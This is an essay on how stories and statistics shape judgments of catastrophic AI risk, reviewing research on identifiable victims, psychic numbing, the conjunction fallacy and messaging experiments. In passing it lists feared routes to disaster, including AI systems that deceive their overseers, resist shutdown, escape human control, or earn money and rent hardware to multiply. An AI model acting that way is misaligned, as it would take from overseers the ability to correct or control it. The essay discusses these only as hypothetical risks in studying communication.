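# Stories and statistics in communicating catastrophic AI risk

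## How numbers and stories shape judgments of very large risks

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, can give numbers, such as a probability or an expected death toll, or tell a story about how the disaster would happen and what it would do to someone. Psychologists and economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in cases involving sick children, famines and road accidents. Their work suggests that very large numbers tend to stir little emotion, and that a good story tends to seem more likely than it is.

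In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside heard a safety alarm. Passengers would react similarly if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster before takeoff.

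### What there is to convey

A road-safety campaign can cite last year's deaths and interview a widow, but a catastrophe from AI has never happened, so someone warning of one has no deaths to cite and no victims to interview. The probability they give is a personal estimate that other well-informed people reject. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain why there is no simple way to settle such disputes. The probability of a unique event does not reduce to a frequency, and people who know different things must be free to assign it different values.

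AI researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Published estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01%.

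Estimates of the risk vary partly because people define "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Estimates also vary with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups that faced nearly the same question, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5%, while the median member of a Harvard audience chose the 40% to 60% range. The audience was self-selected, the wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, so the gap is not reliable evidence of opinion at Harvard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement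 but doesn't show which side is right.

Forecasters can at least define the event precisely. The survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, practised forecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A definition like that makes the answers comparable, though they are still judgments.

A statistical message presents counts, rates or probabilities. A narrative message presents a sequence of events happening to someone. A scenario, such as the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, describes in detail one way the future could go and may include many numbers. Any of these can be vivid, meaning concrete and easy to picture, or dull. A photograph can make a death toll more vivid, for example. Researchers usually measure vividness by asking readers to rate it.

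The purpose of the message also matters. It might be to raise concern, make beliefs more accurate, or prompt action. Experimenters have to measure these outcomes separately, because a large effect on worry need not mean any effect on donations or votes. They usually report the change as an effect size, such as a correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, or a standardized difference d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

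Coxon's post shows that a message can achieve one aim without achieving another. It drew over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, who thought it left the public anxious and without an answer about what to do. That is one journalist's impression, but it illustrates concern without action. As for accuracy, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. He invokes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people encounter it repeatedly. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about the risk.

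### Individual lives and statistical lives

Research on identifiable and statistical victims starts from a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in 1968. He wrote that if the public hears that a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs a costly operation to live until Christmas, "nickels and dimes" will swamp the post office. If people hear instead that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few will reach for their checkbooks. The people who would die without the tax are statistical victims, whom the reader knows only as part of a number. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help one specific, known victim more than anonymous or statistical ones.

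Schelling's example changes several things at once, and Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tried to pull them apart. They proposed four possible causes:

- Vividness: the public sees the girl's face and hears from her parents.
- Certainty: she will die without help, whereas statistical deaths are only expected.
- The proportion of the reference group that help can save: an identified victim is a group of one, all of whom will die, while the same death among 50,000 is a tiny fraction.
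- Timing: people decide about her after the misfortune has struck, and about statistical victims beforehand, when nobody yet feels to blame.

Jenni and Loewenstein found no support for vividness, the explanation most people would expect. In their first study, 85 people rated the importance of rescuing a crash victim in two versions, one describing the victim as "a person" and the other as a young secretary on her way to see her parents. Only 8 rated the secretary higher, 13 rated the anonymous victim higher, and the rest rated them the same. A second study used a realistic news report about a man or woman trapped after an earthquake, and adding a description and a photograph still made no reliable difference. Certainty mattered in one test but not in others, and timing never had a reliable effect in the predicted direction.

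The proportion of lives saved did affect judgments. Of 86 people, 44 thought saving all 25 people who die each year at an interchange was more important than saving 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on all American roads, while 13 thought the opposite. The second study gave similar but slightly weaker evidence. Jenni and Loewenstein conceded that saving 25 out of 25 may sound more effective or more believable. They also thought the preference was a poor basis for policy, because anyone can choose the denominator.

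It is not obvious how this applies to AI. On the proportion account, people judge a measure by the share of a group it would save, so preventing extinction would carry the most weight because everyone would otherwise die. But a policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% does not save a fixed share of people. It would most likely not change the outcome, but if it did, it would save everyone.

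Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportion was the whole explanation, and their test is closer to the situation of a future victim. They varied only whether the victim had already been chosen, by chance or by a charity, and told donors nothing more about that person in either case. Students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with a student who had lost theirs. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the recipient's number and $2.12 if they had not yet drawn it. Passers-by in Pittsburgh, asked to give part of $5 towards a house for a needy family, gave $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it was about to choose.

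The victims of an AI disaster that kills some people and spares others are undetermined in this sense. A writer can invent a victim and name her, but these donors were responding to real people.

### Psychic numbing

Schelling compared one life with many, while Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, examines how feelings weaken as the number of victims grows. His paper *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) asks why decent people have repeatedly ignored genocide. He argues that affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad, gives information its meaning and moves people to act, but responds poorly to quantity. He calls this weakening of feeling psychic numbing, a term Robert Jay Lifton coined for the way rescue workers at Hiroshima shut off their feelings to function. A related term, compassion fade, covers any fall in sympathy or help as the number of people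 in need rises.

Slovic presents the theory as a series of curves, with the number of lives on the horizontal axis and the value of saving them on the vertical axis. If every life counts equally, the curve is a straight line, and saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. He allows that the line might reasonably bend upwards, because a very large loss also threatens the survival of the community. Extinction would be the extreme case of that argument.

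Both of those curves describe how people should value lives. To describe how people actually value them, Slovic first borrows from research on the senses. Perceived brightness or loudness often follows a power law, ψ = Φ^β, where Φ is the physical intensity, ψ is the sensation and β is usually below 1. If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. The same law applied to lives gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, so people barely notice the difference between saving 87 people and saving 88.

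In an experiment, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute must save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The second answer would have stayed at 9,000 if respondents had cared only about the number of lives saved, or risen to 174,000 if they had cared only about the proportion, so they seem to have considered both.

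Because the curve flattens, people's feelings greatly understate how much worse extinction is than a smaller disaster. If, for illustration, felt value grew as the square root of the number of deaths, 8 billion deaths would feel only about 894 times as bad as 10,000, despite being 800,000 times as many. Going from 4 billion deaths to 8 billion would add only about 41% to the feeling. Nobody has measured the exponent for human extinction, so the true figures may differ, but with any exponent below 1, feeling grows more slowly than the number of deaths.

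Slovic thinks even this curve is too optimistic, because it implies that people's strong response to the early deaths persists as the toll climbs. In his last curve, the response peaks at a single life, begins to fall at two and collapses at some larger number. He based it on experiments in which people donated more to one child than to a pair or a group, though researchers still dispute how well such results replicate. If this curve is right, people could respond less to the death of everyone than to the death of one child.

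Slovic wants vivid, personal reporting of atrocities, but he does not trust feeling to produce an adequate response, since it favours single victims and sensational events close to home, and is hard to sustain. He argues that feeling can draw attention to a wrong, but that people should then deliberate to correct its errors about scale, and build laws and institutions that compel a response whether or not anyone is moved at the time. He admits that his own example, the Genocide Convention of 1948, is discouraging because states have mostly failed to honour it. He also says the psychological account needs further testing.

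*The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, the announcement of a lecture by Paul and Scott Slovic at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, extends the argument to catastrophes from violence, poverty, disease and natural disasters. It does not list AI, which fits awkwardly because the institutions Slovic proposes would act once information about a genocide becomes known. To prevent extinction, they would have to act before the deaths.

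### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

A scenario may move people when numbers fail to, because it supplies causes, actors and a sequence that help the reader picture the result. But it can also make probability estimates less accurate. An estimate of an unprecedented event may be impossible to check against the facts, but anyone can check whether it is consistent with the same person's other estimates. Under the simplest consistency rule, the conjunction rule, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens.

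In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

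The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, which rules out the possibility that they compared the two and took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". A limitation of this design is that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves, so the inconsistency appears only between the groups.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people overestimate the probability of two events happening together when one is a plausible cause of the other. Asked about a Russian invasion and a break in relations, people naturally consider how likely a break would be if Russia invaded. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two together. Similarly, 245 students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people than to such a flood anywhere in North America from any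 cause. A lawyer who guesses at a motive strengthens the case in the same way, although each added guess can only make the whole account less probable.

A long scenario can be unlikely even if readers find every step convincing. If a story of AI catastrophe has ten steps, each 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all ten occur is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For the whole story to be 90% likely, each step would need to be about 99% likely. If each step were 50% likely, the whole story would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

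Sceptics can rightly use this arithmetic against any particular story of disaster, but a catastrophe could happen in many ways, and p(doom) is meant to cover all of them. The fears that Axios reported include people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. If there were twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, any single one would be unlikely, but the chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%.

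Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about "in many unlikely ways". This can make a single story seem too probable and the total risk seem too small. They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

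The conjunction rule also limits the many-routes reply, because the routes are rarely independent. If every scenario in a group requires AI systems to escape human control, and the chance of that is 10%, then the group's combined probability cannot exceed 10%, however many scenarios it contains. Deliberate misuse by people does not require that step, so it needs a separate estimate. Refuting one scenario therefore does little to lower the total probability unless the refutation also undermines a step that the others share, and adding a scenario does little to raise it unless the new one avoids the steps that readers already doubt.

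## Experiments on victims, death tolls and narratives

### The named child and the statistics

Schelling only imagined how the public would respond to a sick girl and to a hospital budget. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested a similar contrast with real money. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to complete an unrelated survey and handed them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and showed her picture. Another gave statistics, such as three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. A third contained both.

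Among the 159 participants, those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38 on average, and those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14. Those who saw both gave $1.43, which was not reliably more than the statistics-only group gave. Adding statistics to the story seemed to remove most of its advantage.

In another experiment, with 121 people, half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Without the lesson, people gave on average $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made donations more consistent only by reducing what people gave to Rokia. People who solved arithmetic problems before reading the letter also gave less to Rokia than people who had answered questions about their feelings, while donations in response to the statistics did not reliably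 differ. These results give some reason to doubt the hope of Slovic, one of the experimenters, that deliberation can correct the errors of feeling.

The letters also differed in how much a donation seemed able to achieve. Rokia's letter said that any donation would go to her and change her life for the better. The statistical letter described millions of hungry people in several countries, for whom a few dollars could do very little. Small and colleagues accepted that this "drop in the bucket" feeling may have contributed to the results, but doubted that it could explain the effects of the lesson or the arithmetic.

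### Does the victim effect replicate?

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, averaged 41 effects from earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. The overall correlation between identifying a victim and helping was r = .05, which corresponds to a standardized difference, d, of about 0.10. If donations followed a bell curve, a random reader of the victim version would give more than a random reader of the statistical version about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the Pennsylvania experiments, individual donations typically varied by about $2 around the average, so a d of 0.10 would be worth about 20 cents, compared with the gaps of $1.24 and $1.66 found in those experiments.

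Even r = .05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which biases an average of published results upward. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data with a method that adjusts for this bias and estimated r = .002, which would change the 53% to 50.1%. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The largest experiments in the set had already suggested little or no effect. One, with 12,802 participants, found r = .004.

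Maier and colleagues also repeated two of the Pennsylvania experiments. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only recorded attempt and classes it as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations (at most 0.3%, at the upper end of the margin of error). The replication found no victim effect, so it also found no sign that a lesson or added statistics reduced one.

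In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov told Israeli students about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Including names, ages and pictures increased the amount students would contribute for the single child but not for the group. In a close replication with 1,835 American participants, contributions were about the same for one child and for eight, and for identified and unidentified children. The only reliable difference was that people offered less to children described as Russian, a condition the original experiment lacked.

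One defence of the original findings is that Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, and people may be freer with imaginary money than with real money. This is a fair objection to their replication, but it does little to defend Kogut and Ritov's finding, because their original experiment was also hypothetical (they found a similar result with real money in another). The American replication did differ from the original in other ways. It capped donations at $5, and so many people offered the maximum that the cap could have hidden a difference. It also used slightly distorted photographs. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, but conceded that differences between their materials and earlier ones might be responsible.

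The effect might also exist only under certain conditions. Lee and Feeley thought it was reliable mainly for a single victim, and in appeals with features such as a photographed child, poverty, a victim with little responsibility for the need, and a request for money. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, while people in a good mood showed no such preference. Either account could be true, but researchers who divide a set of studies into enough groups will usually find an effect in some of them, and selective reporting can produce the same pattern.

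A review of 21 systematic reviews still lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise donations. It relies on a 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, who found r = .13 across 47 effects. The review's last search was in March 2021, before Maier and colleagues published. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences*, says later work has reached very different conclusions from both meta-analyses. He also led an audit of replications in research on giving. According to Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the audit found that the victim effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The field experiments matter most here because the objection about hypothetical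 money doesn't apply to them.

The best current estimate is that naming a victim adds little or nothing to donations on average, though it may still change how people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found that identifying a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one of its experiments, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer raised emotion but lowered willingness to donate, compared with a description of a hospital's work. But the American replication found no difference in how much distress people felt about identified and unidentified children, so even the effect on feelings is uncertain.

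### Judging one appeal or comparing two

People usually see one appeal at a time, but officials and large donors often compare several. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, tested whether comparing appeals changes people's preferences. He described medical projects that cost the same amount and asked people to rate them from 0 to 100, divide a hypothetical budget between them, or choose one. The patients were children with cancer in one experiment and people with COVID-19 in another.

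When people saw a single project, they rated helping one identified patient about as highly as helping three unidentified ones. The average ratings were 80 and 80 for the children, and 56 and 60 for the COVID-19 patients. When people saw both projects side by side, they rated helping the three patients much higher, by 87 to 63 for the children and 77 to 49 for the COVID-19 patients. When they had to pick one project, only 13% chose the single identified patient.

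Identification still helped when the numbers were equal. People rated projects helping three identified patients 8 to 10 points higher than projects helping three unidentified ones when judging them separately, and 65% to 73% chose the identified patients in a direct comparison. A name and a face can apparently decide the choice when the numbers are equal, but they rarely outweigh two extra lives once people can see the trade-off. Erlandsson's explanation is that most people agree that saving more lives is better, but have trouble judging whether three is a lot without something to compare it with.

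Comparison can also favour the smaller number. Erlandsson also asked people about projects for patients who needed help now and patients who would need it in a year. People who saw only one of these projects rated them about equally. When people saw both, 98.5% chose helping six patients now over six in a year, and 80% chose helping *four* patients now over six in a year. Comparing a future catastrophe with a present harm to show how much larger the catastrophe is may therefore also draw attention to its main disadvantage, which is that it is in the future.

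### Larger death tolls

The effect of identifying a victim is a separate question from the effect of adding victims. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that the two work through different mental processes. Psychic numbing concerns the number of victims, so it could be real even if the identifiable victim effect is not.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, whose question about medical grants Slovic used, also found that people valued saving 4,500 lives more when 11,000 lives were at risk than when 250,000 were. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues set out to replicate two of the 1997 studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*, which other researchers now cite as a reason for caution about the original conclusion.

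Erlandsson's experiments separately tested whether people respond to proportions, and found a large effect. People gave an average rating of 79 to a project that would treat all six patients in need, and 44 to one that would treat six out of 100. In a second experiment, the ratings were 78 and 50. People still rated the project with the higher proportion more highly when it saved fewer people. Participants who saw only one project rated saving four out of four at 73, and those who saw both rated it at 80, compared with 63 for saving six out of 100. When they had to choose between the two, however, 54% chose the project that would save six.

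These experiments vary how many people remain unsaved, so they cannot show whether feeling declines as more people need help. Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested that more directly in a 2014 paper on compassion fade. They measured sympathy through people's own reports and physiological responses, and concluded that it may begin to fall with the second child in need. Describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline, which suggests that the decline comes more from seeing the children as separate individuals than from the number itself.

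Later results are mixed. Moche and colleagues, including Västfjäll, found compassion fade in the last of their experiments. But the American replication found no reliable difference between one child and eight, and Meier concluded in *Compassion for all* (2023) that real donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe contradict compassion fade. In a later summary, *The Compassion Fade Effect* (2025), Meier notes that laboratory donors tend to favour smaller groups when they see one request and larger groups when they compare several. A crowdfunding site makes comparison easy, which may be why its donors behave differently.

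People who give the same amount for eight children as for one are ignoring the other seven, but the larger number has not made them give less. Maier and colleagues interpreted their own results this way, as insensitivity to the number of victims. This interpretation fits Slovic's flattening curve better than the one that collapses. On this evidence, communicators should expect a larger death toll to add much less concern than it ought to, but they have no strong reason to expect it to reduce concern. None of these experiments involved anything close to eight billion deaths, so applying them to extinction is a very large extrapolation.

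### Stories and statistics as persuasion

Communication researchers have also studied stories that are not about a victim and outcomes other than donations, often in messages about health. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard compared people who received a narrative with people who did not. The narrative shifted beliefs (r = .17), attitudes (r = .19) and intentions (r = .17) towards the position it favoured. An r of .17 means that a random reader of the story would agree with that position more than a random non-reader about 60% of the time. The estimate for behaviour was higher, at r = .23, but came from only a few studies.

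Those figures show only that a story is better than no story. Zebregs and colleagues compared narrative with statistical evidence directly in a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages. They found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while narratives did more to change intentions, and suggested that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning and intentions more on emotion. A message meant to help people understand a risk may therefore need to differ from one meant to get them to act, though stating an intention is much easier than acting on it.

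Freling and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis. Statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes overall, but anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, as when a threat was severe or concerned their own health. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but it is less clear whether readers feel that it concerns them personally, so it is hard to say whether statistics or anecdotes would persuade them more.

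"Persuasive" here means moving people in the intended direction, whether or not their estimates of a risk become more accurate. By this definition, the invasion story that inflated the Istanbul forecasters' estimates was persuasive.

Communicators can also use numbers to show people how much good their help would do. A 2026 meta-analysis by Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found a fairly strong correlation (r = .42) between how effective people thought a charity was and how much they gave. When experimenters manipulated effectiveness, the correlation was only r = .03, though the 95% confidence interval (−.10 to .17) leaves room for a modest benefit. Perhaps people come to think well of charities they already want to support, or perhaps the manipulations were too weak to change their minds. But Bekkers' audit, as Lake reports, found that donors do give more when overheads are low or when their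 gift is likely to push a campaign past its target. Both give donors an easily understood fact about their own money, which a figure for lives saved per dollar may not.

Bergh and Reinstein pooled six experiments that added analytical information to charitable appeals and found an effect close to zero. Such information may therefore not ruin an emotional appeal, even though the $1.43 average donation for Rokia with statistics seemed to suggest that it would.

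### Choosing which extinction risk to reduce

People who care about a catastrophe still have to decide what to do about it, and the numbers make that difficult. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks, one of 50% and one of 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A government can either cut the larger risk to 40% or eliminate the smaller one. Cutting the larger risk raises the chance of survival to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, while eliminating the smaller one raises it only to 0.5 × 1, or 50%. Yet both options remove ten percentage points of risk, and eliminating a danger completely sounds better.

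Surviving one extinction risk is worthless if another kills everyone, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among such risks. If *s* is the current probability of surviving a risk, and each unit of money adds *a* to that probability, one more unit multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + *a*/*s*. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*, meaning one that is cheap to reduce, likely to kill everyone, or both. Spending on that risk raises *s* and therefore the ratio, so eventually some of the money should go to another risk.

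The results can be counterintuitive. In one of Elga and colleagues' examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% of 40%) rather than a 3.2% chance (4% of 80%).

Elga and colleagues then asked people to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three risks, telling them the probability of each disaster and how much the money could reduce it. They analysed answers from 2,072 Americans who passed an attention check. Participants didn't face the choice between the 50% and 10% risks above, but they made the same kind of mistake. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the catastrophes that humanity was least likely to survive. They did better at favouring risks that were cheap to reduce.

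Presenting the numbers differently did not help. One group saw the probability of avoiding each disaster instead of the probability that it would happen, and divided the money in much the same way. Another group was also told how many times the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which is the hard part of the calculation. Their allocations were no better, and 59% of people given this version failed the attention check, compared with about a third of those given the other versions.

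The participants were members of the public considering abstract risks, and in the experiment each extra dollar bought the same reduction in risk, which is rarely true in practice. Policymakers with real proposals might do better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing them complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk of extinction, so they don't have to combine the separate risks in their heads. Elga and colleagues have not tested whether this works.

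## Experiments with messages about AI risk

A few researchers and campaigners have tested messages about AI itself. Some randomly assigned people to different messages and compared the results. Others asked people which message they preferred or watched focus groups react. These two methods give weaker evidence of a message's effects.

### One victim of AI, or many

The closest test of a story against statistics was an honours thesis project led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Ward and colleagues wrote short accounts of AI harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each account had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. They drafted the accounts with GPT-4 in June 2023, then edited them to be similar in length and tone.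 The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one account and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

Concern rose whichever version people read, but slightly more when they read about an individual victim (b = −.06, p = .016). The minus sign means that people who read statistics ended up 0.06 points less concerned on the response scale. Ward and colleagues' summary does not give the scale, but 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale and 1% on a seven-point one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the p-value and sample size imply a standardized difference of roughly 0.11. That is almost the same as Lee and Feeley's average for charity experiments, which fell nearly to zero after Maier and colleagues' correction. An effect this small needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

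Ward and colleagues think the victim stories worked by being more vivid. Readers' ratings of vividness accounted for .04 of the .06 difference, and the rest was not reliably different from zero. One of their figure captions describes the victim stories as *less* vivid, but this is probably a mistake, since the analysis would then imply that vivid stories make people less concerned. Even if the victim stories were more vivid, that may not be why they worked, because people who were worried by a story for some other reason may have called it vivid afterwards. Jenni and Loewenstein added vivid details to only some descriptions and found no reliable effect.

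The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports. This is weak evidence that an invented victim can be compelling, since it rests on a single story. None of the stories was about extinction, but Ward and colleagues also give advice on communicating existential risk. They suggest replacing an abstract puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell with an account of AI systems that earn money, rent hardware and multiply into the billions, though they tested neither.

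A story can also cast the reader as the victim. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event, and tests it in two randomized experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and one on satellite cybersecurity (894). Neither was about AI risk, but both concerned dangers that most people have never experienced. In the first, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. Other participants read a fixed story written by experts.

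People who wrote about themselves felt closer to the risk than people who read the fixed story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for policies to address the risk rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the margin of error reached zero. The fixed story about science funding followed a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so it differed from the participants' own stories in plot as well as main character. Both gains in closeness were about three times the effect on concern that Ward and colleagues found. The science experiment also shows that people can feel much closer to a risk without becoming much more willing to support a policy.

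### Arguments and probabilities

In September 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts published an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After reading an argument in the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. People who chose from a list of ranges gave substantially lower probabilities than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal.

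The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though people who warn about AI often cite experts. The version published in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives 0.4% to 5% as the typical range of median estimates from groups such as AI researchers and forecasters. At least half the participants had started at 11% or higher, and a reader of the poll suggested that the argument did badly because these participants learned from it that experts were less worried than they were.

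If that explanation is right, someone who quotes 5% to show that experts take extinction seriously may reassure a listener who had guessed 20%. That fails if the aim is to raise concern, but it may be a success if the aim is accuracy, because a person who has barely thought about the question has some reason to move towards the estimates of people who have. The poll cannot confirm the explanation, since everyone who read the argument saw the same figures, and only about 45 people read each argument in the main round. A better test would give some people the median estimate and others a higher one, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%.

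Grace and Young also included an irrelevant argument as a control, namely that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third from last at raising estimates of the chance of doom, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Asking people whether a message is convincing is evidently a poor way to learn whether it changes their minds.

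In a small first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. But counterarguments don't always lower estimates. At the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among the 89 people matched across both surveys rose from 50% to 70%.

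The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from ranges such as 40% to 60% and the median could only move by jumping to the next range. The mean rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

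The study had no comparison group, and Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves. Some people may have moved towards the speaker's view because they had just listened to it for an hour. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, which might mean they had learned something or only that they had heard a persuasive speaker.

### Extinction against nearer harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should start with harms closer to everyday life than extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing from four messages the one most likely and the one least likely to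 make them act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme mattered more than the tactic, and messages about jobs and children did well however the writers framed them. Among the tactics, direct statements of risk did better than storytelling or appeals to what other people think.

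One storytelling message did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. In it, someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message is a single sentence with almost no character or sequence of events, so its failure is weak evidence of how a long scenario like *AI 2027* or a film would do.

More seriously, asking people to pick the most motivating message does not measure persuasion. A forced choice ranks the themes against each other but doesn't show how many of them would motivate people, which could be all or none. It also relies on people predicting their own behaviour. Someone who already fears losing their job may pick a message about jobs that has no further effect on them. Nobody measured concern before and after, or counted signatures on a petition.

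Other research by Trippenbach and colleagues also complicates the result. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. And when pollsters ask about each worry separately, concern about extinction is not far below concern about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about jobs. People may worry about both and still put jobs first when they have to choose.

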